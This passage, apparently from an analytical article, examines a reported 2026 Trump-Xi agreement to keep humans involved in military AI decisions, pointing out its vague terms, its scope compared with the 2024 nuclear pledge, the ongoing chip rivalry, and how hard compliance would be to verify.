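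The word "superintelligence" makes the promise's time frame unclear. In its usual sense, superintelligence does not exist yet, so a promise about it would restrict no current weapon. But the White House had said after a September summit that Trump and Xi would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and in that sense the promise covers systems already in use. In Shenzhen they discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Each government can therefore interpret the promise as it prefers.

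Bessent's sentence also contains two standards. He began with "any" military decision but ended by saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions." Firing on one truck from a drone is a military decision, but few people would call it a major action. "Involved" is equally vague, since it could mean that an officer examines every target or only that an officer switches the system on.

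Still, the reported agreement goes further than the 2024 pledge. That pledge covered only nuclear launch, which neither leader was likely to hand over to AI anyway. If the new agreement applies to conventional operations, it restricts something both armies want to automate.

Fear of AI may have led the two governments to negotiate, as Kritski and Almeida would expect, but it did not end their competition over AI. Days before the summit, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. Neither he nor the Geneva delegates proposed a maximum failure rate for military AI systems, so each army still sets the threshold that concerns Khlaaf and Myers West.

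*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Verification will be especially hard because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike. Until the two countries can verify compliance, each will have to guess how likely the other is to comply.
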